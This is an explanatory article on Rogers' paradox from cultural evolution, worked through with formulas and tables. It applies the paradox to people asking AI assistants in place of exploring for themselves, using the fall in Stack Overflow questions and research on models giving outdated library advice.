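# Rogers' paradox and the loss of independent human exploration through reliance on AI

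## Individual learning, social learning and reliance on AI

Rogers' paradox is a result in the theory of cultural evolution, which studies how behaviour and knowledge spread through populations by learning instead of by genes. In 1988, the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that low-effort copying can spread through a population and leave its members, on average, no better off than if each had learned alone. For decades the result was mainly a puzzle about animals and early humans. It has lately drawn interest because people now ask AI systems about things they used to investigate for themselves, and developers built those systems largely from what people had written.

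Ten years ago, a programmer whose program broke after an update to a library (a package of ready-made code that other programs call on) would have read the error message, tried a few changes and searched the web. If she found nothing, she would have described the problem on Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions. If she worked out the cause herself, she might have posted that too. Today she pastes the error into an AI assistant and has a fix within a minute. This saves her an hour, perhaps an afternoon, but other people lose the public record. An old Stack Overflow thread held the answer, the objections to it and often a warning that the fix stopped working in a later version. Her chat stays in her own history, so the next person with the same problem has to start from scratch or ask an assistant too.

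The number of new questions on Stack Overflow has fallen accordingly. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, gives 207,169 for March 2014, the peak; 109,120 for November 2022, when ChatGPT came out; 17,915 for December 2024; and 969 for September 2026. AI cannot explain the whole decline, since almost half of the monthly volume had gone before ChatGPT came out, and many users blame the site's habit of closing questions quickly and its rough tone with beginners. But the decline was much faster afterwards. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 70% of respondents look for answers by asking an AI, and 64% visit the site less for simple questions. About 16% visit it more, to check where an AI answer came from.

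How much this matters depends on which questions have disappeared. A beginner who reposts a question answered in 2015 adds little. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, sorted a sample of questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. Basic questions fell from a third of the total before ChatGPT to about 7% three years after its release, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The easy questions vanished almost entirely from topics on which the site already held plenty of material. However, these are shares of a shrinking total. If the Python shares held for the whole site, advanced questions would have dropped from roughly 16,000 a month in late 2022 to about 2,200 in late 2025. This crude estimate suggests that the site lost hard questions as well as duplicates.

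In a reply reprinted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company Stack Overflow accuses its critics of confusing a change in how people reach knowledge with the loss of that knowledge. It points out that its users' posts now train AI models and improve their answers. This is a fair point about old answers, which are still there, but it does less to explain where answers about next year's software will come from.

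### The terms

Individual learning, which biologists also call asocial learning, means finding something out from the world by trial, observation or one's own reasoning. The programmer does it when she changes one line at a time until the fault goes away. Social learning means acquiring a behaviour or belief from another person, a text or an AI system, as she does when she applies a colleague's fix. Other animals do both. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* (Morishita and Suzuki, 2026) describes Adélie penguins that wait at the water's edge until one of them goes in. If no predator appears, the rest follow. The first penguin learns individually and bears the risk, and the others learn socially from its survival.

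Exploration is individual learning whose results become available for others to copy. A programmer who traces a fault and tells nobody has learned individually; once she posts the cause, she has explored. (Psychologists and computer scientists often use the word more broadly, for trying any option of uncertain value, such as an unknown restaurant when one already has a favourite.)

A learner's payoff is the benefit of acting correctly minus the cost of learning. Let a right answer be worth 1, and let c be the cost of finding it. If c = 0.3, a programmer who diagnoses the fault herself gets a payoff of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. In the biological models, the payoff is fitness, meaning survival and reproduction.

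A strategy's payoff often depends on how many others use it, which is called frequency dependence. For example, a shortcut through side streets saves less time as more drivers take it. An equilibrium is a mix of strategies at which nobody gains by switching, so the mix stops changing. Traffic reaches an equilibrium when the shortcut has become as slow as the main road.

### Why copying is cheap, and how copies go out of date

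Copying saves the effort of working something out independently. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, a paper on why humans could settle almost every habitat on Earth, compare it to "cheating on a test" because the copier does as well as the person copied without studying. Biologists have measured the savings directly in some animals. Reader (2016), in *Animal social learning*, cites experiments in which black rats saved considerable time and energy by using a learned technique for stripping pine cones, which young rats pick up by stealing half-opened cones from their mothers.

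Learning from others sometimes decides who survives. Boyd and colleagues give the example of Sir John Franklin's expedition, which became trapped in ice at King William Island in the Canadian Arctic in 1846. The men had ample supplies and an extensive library, but all of them died. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived around that island for almost a thousand years. When Roald Amundsen wintered there in 1903 and 1904, he learned from them how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and handle dog sleds, and his crew survived. Copying is very often the best choice for the individual, and the problem Rogers' paradox describes starts from this fact.

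A copied answer may be out of date, because somebody found it earlier and the world may have changed since, whereas a person who learns directly from the world learns how things are now. Let u be the rate of change, the probability that what was right in one period is no longer right in the next, and set it at 0.05. Suppose also that copying subtracts nothing from the benefit of a right answer and that a superseded answer never becomes right again. Then an answer found one period ago is still right with probability 0.95, and copying it yields 0.95 on average, well above the 0.7 from finding out for oneself. After seven periods the probability has fallen to 0.95⁷, or about 0.70, and copying no longer has an advantage. After fourteen it is below a half. Even if every copy was perfect, the answer can become stale, meaning that it was once right and no longer is.

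The typical copied answer gets older as more people copy. In Boyd and colleagues' account, while copiers are rare, most of the people around them have learned from the world directly, so a copier gets fresh information without having to gather it and does better than those who did. Copying then spreads, either because others notice this advantage or through natural selection. Copiers increasingly copy other copiers, and the chains back to somebody who observed the world directly grow longer, which leaves more time for the world to change. Copying keeps spreading until the losses from outdated answers cancel out the benefit of not having to learn directly. Boyd and colleagues call this free riding because a copier uses information without contributing any.

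It is less certain whether real people free-ride this way. Economic theory predicts that they will. When nobody can keep others from using a discovery, each person has reason to wait for someone else to make it, so too few discoveries get made. Morishita and Suzuki find that experiments have given mixed results. In some group tasks, people explored less than they did alone, though the group as a whole performed better. In another experiment, people who watched highly exploratory partners explored more themselves. They also report their own finding that people tend to choose to learn from partners who explore less, probably because steady behaviour looks competent. If that holds outside the laboratory, people who explore cannot count on others learning from them, even when they produce the new information.

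### What a person copies when she asks an AI system

A language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, starts out as a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers show it a passage of text, have it predict the next word or word fragment, and adjust the numbers slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. They repeat this over an enormous collection of books, websites, code and discussions. To predict how a Stack Overflow answer continues, for example, the model has to learn which fixes go with which problems. At this stage it continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore have people write sample answers, or compare two of the model's answers and mark the better one, and then adjust the numbers to make answers of the preferred kind more likely. The model thus gets most of its content from human writing and much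 of its standard for a good answer from human raters.

The sources of the programmer's answer are fairly well documented. Han and colleagues note that LLaMA, an early Meta model whose training data the company described publicly, was trained partly on text from Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. They also note that OpenAI signed a partnership with Stack Overflow in 2024. The fix her assistant gave is largely a blend of what strangers posted there. Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, treat an AI system as a social learner that copies the whole population at once, so a person who asks it copies many people in a single step.

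This description has limits, because developers also train models on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as code that must pass a set of tests, and an assistant can search the web or run the program before it replies. Answers checked in this way depend partly on the world itself, not only on what earlier writers said. Still, much of what a model produces comes straight from its training and can be out of date. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model's training text ends at some date. If a software library changes after that date, the model may keep recommending the old usage without indicating any uncertainty.

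*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 29 versions of three widely used Python libraries, comparing functions that had stayed the same with functions that had changed, appeared or disappeared. Even the strongest models in the test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 5 to 10 points lower on the changing functions than on the unchanged ones, and the gap was widest for the newest versions. Some of the errors were strictly stale answers, meaning calls that would have been correct in a different version, but many others were mix-ups between functions of the same library. Telling the models which version the program used made no difference, while giving them the relevant documentation raised their accuracy by 10 to 20 points.

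Newer models have come out since, and the test allowed neither tools nor extended reasoning, so the figures probably overstate how often a programmer with a current assistant runs into the problem. On tools, Cipollone and colleagues seem right to reply that an assistant looks something up only when there is a sign of a gap in its knowledge, and that an outdated call that still runs gives no such sign. Documentation helps only if somebody has found out how the new version behaves and written it down.

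One difference between asking an AI system and copying a neighbour is that nearly everybody can copy the same AI system. When a villager copies a neighbour who is wrong, the people next door may copy someone else who is right. But a few AI systems serve a very large share of those who ask. In Stack Overflow's survey, Claude Code stood at 66% and GitHub Copilot at 59% among coding agents, which are assistants that write and run code themselves. Answers from a shared source can still vary. KIberblick describes teams in which five people ask their assistants the same question and get five slightly different replies. But the replies draw on the same training, so if that training is out of date on some point, it is out of date for all five people.

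The other difference is that what people write after asking the system may train its successor, whereas a neighbour's knowledge does not depend on what the people who copied him write down. If the programmer investigates and publishes what she found, the next model can learn from it. If she posts the assistant's answer as her own, the next model learns from its predecessor. Over generations, this can lead to model collapse, in which models degrade and rare content disappears first. Stack Overflow banned AI-written posts soon after ChatGPT appeared, though Han and colleagues call the enforcement imperfect. If she posts nothing, which is now the usual case, the next model has one fewer report about the new library to learn from. According to KIberblick, it is an open question whether documentation and published code can make up for the missing discussions.

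Whether all this adds up to a loss turns on three questions:

- Does reliance on AI reduce exploration? An hour saved on an old fault could go into a new problem, and the programmer could publish what she learns there. The fall in posted questions shows only that less of the work is visible on one site.
- Does a reduction matter if AI systems explore for themselves? Stack Overflow has opened a trial service on which software agents exchange solutions and verify them. If agents test things against the world and share what they find, fresh answers need not come from people.
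- Which ways of relying on AI avoid the loss? The programmer could check the assistant's fix against the current documentation, or try to find the fault before she asks, or post the result afterwards. Each of these costs her some of the time she saved, and most of the benefit of posting goes to other people.

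## Rogers' model and why cheap copying leaves a population no better off

Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, addressed a dispute over sociobiology, the attempt to explain human behaviour by natural selection. Critics held that biology constrains culture too weakly to matter, so evolutionary models would reveal little about why people's behaviour differs. Sociobiologists replied that natural selection had produced the capacity for culture, and would have altered or removed it if what people learned from each other tended to lower their chances of surviving and having children. They concluded that learned behaviour should tend to raise fitness.

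Both sides presented their premise as a general truth about culture or evolution, so one counterexample would refute it. Rogers imagined a species called the snerdwump and worked out how its ways of learning would evolve.

### The assumptions

Snerdwumps have to match their behaviour to surroundings that change. Rogers compares them to rats choosing what to eat. A rat that samples unfamiliar food sometimes swallows poison, while one that copies an elder's diet runs less risk but never discovers a new food. The model reduces this choice to four assumptions:

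- The environment changes between one generation and the next with probability u, and a change makes the old behaviour useless.
- Some snerdwumps are learners. A learner examines the environment for itself, always finds the right behaviour and pays c. Its payoff is 1 − c whatever the others do.
- The rest are copiers. A copier imitates a random member of the previous generation and pays nothing. It ends up right only if that individual was right and the environment has not changed since.
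- Offspring inherit their parent's way of learning, and whichever way pays more becomes more common. This happens so slowly that the accuracy of copying has time to settle at its long-run level for each mix of learners and copiers.

Rogers' environment had only two states, and he counted a wrong behaviour as a loss as large as the gain from a right one. In later versions of the model, including the one in *Cultural evolution with uncertain provision of learning resources* (Ladas, Kavadias and Hutchison-Krupat, 2023), every change brings a state that nobody has met before, and a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The formulas for payoffs and the equilibrium are the same. The later version is easier to follow because a copier's average payoff equals its accuracy, a, which is the probability that its answer is right.

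### From the age of information to the equilibrium

Let h be the share of learners, so that 1 − h is the share of copiers. The accuracy of copying depends on how long ago somebody last checked the behaviour against the world. With probability h, a copier has imitated a learner, and its information is one generation old. With probability (1 − h)h, it has imitated a copier who had imitated a learner, and the information is two generations old. In general, the information is t generations old with probability (1 − h)ᵗ⁻¹h, and it is still right with probability (1 − u)ᵗ. Multiplying the two and adding up over every possible age gives

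a = h(1 − u) + (1 − h)h(1 − u)² + (1 − h)²h(1 − u)³ + …

Each term is the previous one multiplied by (1 − h)(1 − u). The sum of such a series is its first term divided by one minus the multiplier, so

a = (1 − u)h / (u + (1 − u)h).

When nearly everybody learns, a is close to 1 − u, or 0.95 in the running example. As h falls towards zero, a does too, because the chains of copying reach back to a world that no longer exists. The mix stops changing where copying and learning pay the same, at a = 1 − c. Solving for h gives the equilibrium share of learners:

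h* = u(1 − c) / (c(1 − u)).

With u = 0.05 and c = 0.3, this is 0.035 / 0.285, or about 12%. If there are more learners than that, copiers earn more than 0.70 and spread. If there are fewer, copiers earn less than 0.70 and learners recover. At 12% everybody earns 0.70, which is also what everybody would earn if nobody copied. (Copying gets started only if u is smaller than c. In a world that changes faster, even the first copier does worse than the learners around it.)

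| Share of learners | Learner's payoff | Copier's payoff | Average payoff | Share of population that is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.95 (for the first copier) | 0.70 | 100% |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 95% |
| 38% | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 92% |
| 25% | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 87% |
| 12% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 74% |
| 5% | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 51% |

### Why the population overshoots

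Copying raises the average at first, to a peak near 0.81 when about 38% of the population are learners. *Does Culture Evolve?*, a set of Stanford course notes that redraws Rogers' graph, shows the same rise and return to the baseline for his original numbers. The population does not stay at the peak because learners there earn 0.70 while copiers earn 0.88, so learners keep switching to copying until the difference is gone.

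The problem is that individuals have too little incentive to learn for themselves, as the example shows. At equilibrium, a discovery reaches about five copiers on average while it is still right. If the learner had copied instead, it would still have had a right answer to pass on 70% of the time. Learning therefore adds 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 right answers among others, five times the 0.3 that it takes off the learner's own payoff, and the learner receives nothing for them. This benefit to others is a learning externality. Economists use "externality" for an effect on others that the person causing it has no private reason to consider.

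For the same reason, improvements in copying do not benefit the population. Suppose the effort of copying used up a tenth of the value of a right answer. By Rogers' formula, about 18% of the population would then be learners at equilibrium. Eliminating that effort lowers their share to 12%, but the average payoff stays at 0.70. Making individual learning easier does raise the average payoff. If c falls from 0.3 to 0.2, the average rises to 0.80 and the share of learners to 21%. So on Rogers' assumptions, it matters a great deal whether an AI assistant only makes it easier to copy answers or also makes it easier to find things out independently.

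### What the result does not imply

In Rogers' model, copying reduces discovery but cannot end it, because copying loses its advantage when too few individuals explore. The remaining learners explore because it benefits them as much as copying would, not because it helps the group.

In the model, a population with copying is neither better nor worse off at equilibrium than one without. If something pushed the share of learners down to 5%, the average would drop to about 0.50 and stay low until that share recovered.

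When everybody learned, everybody was right, but at equilibrium only 74% are. Average payoffs have not fallen because the population puts so much less effort into learning, which exactly offsets the errors. The population breaks even only if being wrong harms nobody else, as the model assumes, whereas a doctor's outdated belief about a drug also harms her patients.

Rogers cared more about this match between behaviour and environment than about the average payoff. When copying is free, he measured the match by the ratio (1 − c) / (1 − u), which in the running example is the same 74%. The ratio is close to 1 where learning is nearly as efficient as copying, and close to 0 where it is far less efficient. He thought the ratio might be high for the choice of which animals and plants to gather, since their availability changes quickly, and low for hunting techniques. Both general arguments about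 sociobiology therefore failed. Selection can produce a capacity for culture that brings no benefit on average, and it can also keep culture closely matched to the environment.

The word "paradox" fits only if one expects culture to raise fitness. Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009), in *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, call the result "not inherently paradoxical" and say it is puzzling because it conflicts with the evident success of our species. Aoki and Feldman (2014), in *Evolution of learning strategies in temporally and spatially variable environments*, a review of the theory, argue that the paradox is inherent in the derivation. Rogers finds the equilibrium by setting the fitness of learners and copiers equal, and the learners' fitness never changes, so the population's average fitness must equal theirs. This seems right, but it doesn't make the result trivial. Many people had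 assumed that culture raises fitness simply because copying spares individuals the burden of learning for themselves, but that isn't enough. Rogers concluded that if human culture is adaptive, some feature missing from his model must make it so.

### Producers and scroungers

Ecologists knew a similar pattern from animals that feed in groups. Some birds in a flock, the producers, search for food, while others, the scroungers, watch them and eat what the producers find. A scrounger eats well when most birds search and poorly when most wait for others to. Mesoudi's *Model 18*, an online tutorial that rebuilds Rogers' model as a simulation, remarks that nobody expects scroungers to raise a flock's average intake, but that people recognised the same about copiers only through Rogers' model. The parallel is limited because a scrounger eats food that the producer could have had, whereas a copier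 takes nothing from the learner. Copiers harm only those who copy later, by filling the population with older information.

People behave somewhat like this when searching costs money. In *Does Social/Cultural Learning Increase Human Adaptability?*, Kameda and Nakanishi (2003) had 300 Japanese students guess over 60 rounds which of two nests a rabbit was in. The rabbit moved in a fifth of the rounds. A right guess earned 30 yen, and in one version a student could pay 15 yen for an imperfect clue. Some students played alone, while others played in groups of six and saw three other members' previous guesses for free. Fewer students bought clues in groups than alone, and the difference grew as the game went on.

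However, the students in groups also earned more than those who played alone, though they were not right more often. This differs from Rogers' prediction, most likely because a student could decide in every round whether to search, while a snerdwump is a learner or a copier for life. Strategies that combine copying with individual learning are the most studied solution to the paradox.

### How much depends on the other premises

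Rogers himself called the model far too simple to describe human culture realistically. *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* (2024) treats the model as a warning about oversimplified agents. Aoki and Feldman's review gives a better idea of how widely the result holds. Of the eight models they examined for the paradox, two always produce it, four produce it only under some parameter values, and two never produce it.

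The model assumes that everybody faces the same c, which is plainly false of people. If c varies, those who find learning hard can gain by copying those who find it easy, and the population can be better off on average.

Rogers' result depends little on the assumption that individuals copy at random. His graphical argument requires only that copying has a higher payoff than learning when copying is rare and a lower payoff when it is common. Choosing better individuals to copy makes copying more accurate at any given mix of copiers and learners, so copiers become more numerous before the two payoffs meet, but they still meet at 1 − c. Ladas and colleagues report that Boyd and Richerson found the result robust to such choices.

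Deffner and McElreath (2020), in *When Does Selection Favor Learning from the Old?*, added overlapping generations to Rogers' model, and the paradox remained. When right behaviour also helped individuals survive, those who behaved wrongly tended to die sooner, so older individuals were more often right and better to copy. Copiers then reached 98% of the population in one set of simulations, compared with 38% when right behaviour increased only the number of offspring. The population with 98% copiers behaved more appropriately in calm periods, but it took a long time to recover after a change because so few of its members were learning directly from the environment.

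Where individuals copy and settle matters more. Rendell and colleagues placed 6,400 simulated individuals on a grid. When copiers could imitate anyone and offspring could settle anywhere, the results were close to Rogers'. When individuals copied only their neighbours and offspring replaced a neighbour of their parent, copiers took over almost completely across a range of fitness penalties for learning, and average fitness often fell below that of a population of learners. Copiers next to a learner get fresh information without the penalty and do better than the learner, so they keep spreading into the learners' territory. Copiers surrounded by other copiers do badly, but a new learner among them cannot establish itself because its neighbours immediately copy what it finds and outdo it. In a version where low fitness also reduced the chance of survival, some populations died out.

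So the two reassuring features of Rogers' model, that learners never disappear and that the average never settles below 0.70, hold only in a well-mixed population. People do not replace their neighbours, but they may copy the learning habits of whoever nearby seems to be doing well, which could have a similar effect. The grid should not be treated as a forecast, though, because the same local rules raised the average above the learners' level when there were few possible behaviours and a large penalty for learning.

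Rogers also assumed a single behaviour that anybody could discover alone and that loses value over time. Much human knowledge instead improves as people add to it, and no one could discover it alone. *Does Culture Evolve?* describes how the explorers Burke and Wills seem to have died of a vitamin deficiency in the Australian interior in 1861 after eating nardoo, a fern that is toxic unless properly prepared. Aboriginal Australians knew how to prepare it, using knowledge that many people had built up over generations. For such knowledge, c is effectively greater than 1. A population of solitary learners would then not reach 0.70 or anything close to it, so that figure could not be the baseline for the comparison behind the paradox.

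A small change to Rogers' model can produce a gain. Ladas and colleagues kept his learners and copiers but made it uncertain whether any individual would get the resources it needed to learn. Even slight uncertainty was enough for copying to raise average fitness, and the equilibrium contained more learners than before. This suggests that a gain of exactly zero is a special case, although the free-riding that erodes the benefit of copying appears much more widely.

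### When strategies change as fast as information

Rogers assumed that the mix of learners and copiers changes much more slowly than the behaviour they pass on. Franz and Nunn (2009), in *Rapid evolution of social learning*, dropped this assumption. Their simulations updated the mix each generation according to that generation's payoffs and ran for 200,000 generations at each combination of u, c and the value of a right answer.

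For many combinations, average fitness was higher than in a population of learners. The gain was at most about 0.3% when a right answer was worth a tenth of an individual's baseline fitness, roughly 15% when the two were equal, and 120% when a right answer was worth ten times the baseline. It was largest when the environment changed rarely and learning reduced fitness by a moderate amount. Rogers' result remained a good approximation when changes were frequent, the benefits were small, or learning reduced fitness very little or very much.

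The gain arises because the population bears the burden of learning mostly when learning is needed. Just after the environment changes, every copied behaviour is wrong, so learners do far better than copiers and their share rises. Once the right behaviour is common again, copying does better and the learners' share falls. In Rogers' version, the mix responds only to long-run averages, so the same share of individuals bears that burden in calm times as after a change.

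Aoki and Feldman also let strategies and behaviour change together in their model, but they appear to reach the opposite conclusion, finding the paradox throughout. However, they use the geometric mean, which multiplies fitness across generations instead of adding it, because that determines how a lineage grows. A population whose average fitness alternates between 0.50 and 0.98 has a plain mean of 0.74 and a geometric mean of 0.70. Swings between good and bad periods can therefore raise the plain mean without helping a lineage grow faster. For people deciding how to look things up, the plain mean is usually the better measure, since hours saved in one month add to hours saved in the next. Franz and Nunn's gain is therefore more relevant to them than to snerdwumps.

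People can change their habits within days, much faster than developers train new models. Franz and Nunn did not simulate that case, because in their model the next generation can copy a discovery immediately. If a shared source is slow to take in new findings, people who notice that its answers have failed can go back to learning for themselves, but many of them will give up c to make the same discovery before the source catches up. They still earn 0.70 in the meantime, and nearly 1 whenever the source is up to date, so changing habits quickly could leave them better off than Rogers' model predicts.

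This depends on noticing the failure promptly. In the running example, a period of successful copying gains 0.3 over learning alone and a period of relying on a stale answer loses 0.7, so each period in which the failure goes unnoticed cancels the gain from more than two periods of successful copying.

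## Strategies that combine copying with finding out

In Rogers' model, each snerdwump is born a learner or a copier and stays one, whereas people switch between the two throughout the day, often over a single question. In *Why Does Culture Increase Human Adaptability?* (1995), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson found that copying raises the average payoff if it makes individual learning easier or more accurate. If it only spares copiers the effort of learning, the average doesn't change.

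In Rogers' model, the average payoff settles at the learners' payoff, which Rogers fixed at 1 − c. Copying can raise the average only if it helps the people who do the learning.

Suppose farmers must decide each year when to sow. Reading the signs on their land reduces earnings by 0.05 for the half who find them easy to read and by 0.55 for the half who find them hard. Which farmers are in each half changes from year to year. The average reduction is 0.3, so farmers who never copy earn 0.70 on average. Now let them copy whenever the signs are hard to read. Half the population still learns each year, which by Rogers' formula makes a copied date right about 90% of the time. A farmer then earns 0.95 in an easy year and 0.90 in a hard one, or about 0.93 overall. Nobody gains by copying every year, because learning earns more than copying in an easy year.

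Boyd and Richerson's own learners work in much the same way. *Adaptive strategies for cumulative cultural learning* (Ehn and Laland, 2012) describes them as examining the environment, keeping their own conclusion if the evidence is good enough, and otherwise copying someone.

### Copying first and trying first

*Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) extended Rogers' model with critical social learners, who copy an answer, check whether it works, and investigate only if it doesn't. The programmer does this when she applies her assistant's fix, runs the program, and looks for the fault herself only if the program still breaks. The paper also considers conditional social learners, who try to find the answer alone and copy only if that fails, like a programmer who asks the assistant after failing to find the fault for half an hour.

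Conditional social learning makes sense only if individual learning can fail, which it never does in Rogers' model. Let s be the probability that it succeeds. A critical learner's copy is right with probability a, and when it is wrong her own attempt succeeds with probability s, so

chance of success = a + (1 − a)s.

With a = 0.9 and s = 0.5, a critical learner's chance of success, a + (1 − a)s, is 0.95. A conditional learner has the same chance, because s + (1 − s)a is the same number. However, the conditional learner incurs c every time, while the critical learner incurs it only when the copy fails.

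If everybody is a critical learner, the copies improve too, because the people being copied have already discarded what they found didn't work. The equations in *Model 18* give the share of the population that is eventually right as s / (1 − (1 − u)(1 − s)). With u = 0.05 and s = 0.5, this is about 95%, although anyone working alone would be right only half the time.

With s = 1, as in Rogers' model, everybody ends up right, and the average payoff is 1 − 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.985, compared with 0.70 at Rogers' equilibrium. This takes less investigation, because critical learners investigate in one period out of twenty on average, while at Rogers' equilibrium 12% of the population investigates in every period. But critical learners all investigate just after a change, when learning is most useful, as in Franz and Nunn's simulations.

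Enquist and colleagues found that critical social learning is usually evolutionarily stable, which means that once everybody uses it, no rare alternative does better. It is not stable when copying is very unfaithful, when the environment changes very quickly, or when social learning is much more burdensome than individual learning. With unfaithful copying or rapid change, most copies fail and the learner has to learn individually anyway. If copying is very burdensome, even a right answer may not be worth the burden. How often individual learning succeeds makes little difference to the result. Aoki and Feldman are more reserved in their review, which lists this model among those that escape Rogers' paradox only for some parameter values.

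### When the right answer differs from place to place

Rendell and colleagues also let four strategies compete on their grid, where plain copiers could spread even while lowering the average payoff: individual learning, plain copying, and the critical and conditional hybrids. Individual learning now worked only half the time. As long as the whole grid shared one environment, plain copiers did worse than the hybrids around them, so they never became more common than random mutation made them.

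In one set of runs where the right behaviour varied across the grid, neighbouring cells called for the same behaviour only about 44% of the time. A neighbour's behaviour was therefore often wrong for the copier, so critical learners frequently incurred the costs of both copying and individual learning, and conditional learners did better over a much wider range of costs. If answers are simply right or wrong, copying first has the lower expected cost when a times the cost of individual learning exceeds s times the cost of copying, where a is the chance that copying gives the right answer and s is the chance that individual learning does.

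Behaviours on the grid could be partly right. Under the standard penalty, a behaviour one step from the ideal earned half the full payoff, and a behaviour two steps away earned a quarter. This also hurt critical learners, because one who rejected a copied behaviour close to the ideal and then failed to find the ideal alone was left with a random behaviour, which could easily be worse than the copied one.

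Plain copying beat both hybrids when there were only ten possible behaviours and individual learning was unreliable and greatly reduced fitness. With so few behaviours, even a poor copy was never far from the ideal, and correcting it reduced fitness more than the improvement raised it. Rendell and colleagues suggest pottery decoration and rug weaving as human examples, since a weaver can choose among many existing patterns that people like but may struggle to invent a good one.

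### The social learning strategies tournament

All of these strategies came from theorists who wanted models they could solve. To test a wider range, Rendell, Boyd, Cownden and colleagues offered €10,000 for the best strategy in a computer tournament, which drew 104 entries (*Why Copy Others?*, 2010). Each simulated agent faced 100 possible behaviours, most with low payoffs and a few with high ones, and the payoffs changed from time to time. In every round, the agent could try out a behaviour it didn't know, observe another agent, or perform a behaviour it already knew, which was the only way to earn a payoff. Trying and observing each took one round, so copying saved no time, and observations contained errors. Agents that earned more had more offspring, which inherited their strategy.

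The winner was discountmachine, by Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap. Both it and the runner-up learned almost entirely by observing others. The organisers had not expected this, especially since 53% of observations in the first stage taught the observer nothing new, mostly because it already knew the behaviour. Copying worked because agents performed the best behaviour they knew, so observers saw good behaviours, whereas trying something at random gave an average one. When the organisers changed the simulation so that agents no longer performed their best behaviour, copying did poorly.

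Discountmachine also allowed for the age of its information. If a behaviour had paid w when the agent last learned about it t rounds ago, the agent expected it to pay

(1 − u)ᵗ × w + (1 − (1 − u)ᵗ) × (average payoff of all behaviours),

using its own estimate of u. As in Rogers' model, (1 − u)ᵗ is the probability that the information is still current. Successful strategies in general spent few rounds learning and chose the moments when payoffs had just dropped, a sign that the environment had changed.

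The tournament does not show that people can do without individual learning. An agent in the tournament learns a behaviour's payoff as soon as it performs it, so it can check what it has copied without extra effort. The winners also depended on other strategies to make discoveries. When Rendell, Boyd and colleagues gave each finalist a population of its own, the strategies that had placed highest tended to produce the lowest average payoffs, so a strategy that competes very well against others is not necessarily a good one for everybody to use. Populations of pure copiers kept their payoffs high only when copying errors occasionally introduced a new behaviour.

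### An experiment with 4,800 people

In *The experimental evolution of human culture*, Morgan, Suchow and Griffiths (2022) had 4,800 online participants make the decisions for agents in 180 evolutionary simulations. Each simulation ran for 40 generations of 40 agents. Participants judged whether an array of 80 dots contained more blue or more yellow dots, and the right answer switched every ten generations.

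Each participant answered for a simulated agent, whose gene determined what the participant saw. With one version of the gene, the participant saw the dots for a second, long enough that more than 95% of answers in a pilot were right. Seeing the dots reduced the agent's fitness by 0.3, while a right answer added 1, the same ratio as in the running example. With the other version, the participant saw only what earlier participants had chosen. Agents with higher fitness were more likely to pass on their gene.

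The social information came in five forms. Some participants saw the choice of one person from the previous generation, some saw the choices of all 40, and some saw all 120 choices from the last three generations. The rest saw either the 40 or the 120 choices and could also give up 0.15 points of their own score to look at the dots. A right answer earned 1 point.

Participants looked mostly when it was useful, but they did so rarely and late. In the first generation after a switch, when almost everything they could copy was wrong, a typical participant paid to look only 1% to 2% of the time. One generation later, that rate reached 15% among those who saw 40 choices. The raw average was about 25% because a minority looked very often. Among those who saw 120 choices, the typical rate peaked later, at 11%, because the older choices made the outdated answer seem better supported. Overall, 40%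 of participants never looked and 10% looked on most trials.

Even this modest amount of checking helped social learners who did not look at the dots themselves. Among those who saw 40 choices, 19% were right in the first generation after the right answer changed if looking was possible, and 11% if it was not. A generation later, the figures were about 44% and 18%. Most participants otherwise followed the majority strongly, although they knew that the right answer could change. A few habitually went against the majority, which usually lowered their scores but kept the unpopular answer available for others to copy when it became right.

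Morgan and colleagues call this critical social learning, but their participants faced a harder problem than the critical learners in the model. The participants received no feedback on individual answers, so they could discover that a copied answer was wrong only by looking at the dots, which also showed them the right one. Before looking, their only hint of an error was disagreement among earlier participants. After a switch, that disagreement came largely from people who had seen the dots. If fewer people had looked, the old consensus would have lasted longer and the others would have had less reason to check.

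It is also uncertain how far the strong conformity carries over to other tasks. Mesoudi, Chang and colleagues (2014) note in *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* that several research groups have found the opposite in the laboratory, where people copied less than would have been best for them.

### Recognising a bad copy

Critical learners need to notice when a copied answer fails, and conditional learners when their own does. Rendell and colleagues explicitly assume that individuals can tell that a behaviour does not fit the environment without knowing which behaviour would. Eriksson, Enquist and Ghirlanda (2007) found that this ability to evaluate what one might copy matters more to the value of culture than rules such as copying the majority.

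The models usually assume that evaluation takes no effort. Ehn and Laland leave this effort out because, they say, it would merely create a threshold beyond which the more careful strategy is no longer worthwhile. But deciding which questions people can safely copy answers to depends on that threshold, and the running example shows where it lies.

Let k be the payoff a learner gives up to check a copy. Suppose that checks never err, copying does not reduce the payoff, and individual learning always succeeds. A plain copier's payoff is a, and a critical learner's is a + (1 − a)(1 − c) − k. Checking is worthwhile only if k is less than (1 − a)(1 − c), the chance that the copy is bad times what the learner gains by replacing it. In a population of critical learners, a = 0.95, so this limit is 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035.

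If checking lowers a learner's payoff by more than that, plain copiers can benefit from other people's checking without doing any themselves. As plain copiers spread, copies become less reliable and checking becomes more valuable, until both strategies have the same payoff, at a = 1 − k/(1 − c). This is also the average payoff. It falls to 0.70 when k reaches c(1 − c), or 0.21. Above that value of k, critical learners disappear and Rogers' equilibrium returns.

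| Cost of checking (k) | Share who check | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.985 |
| 0.035 | 100% | 0.95 |
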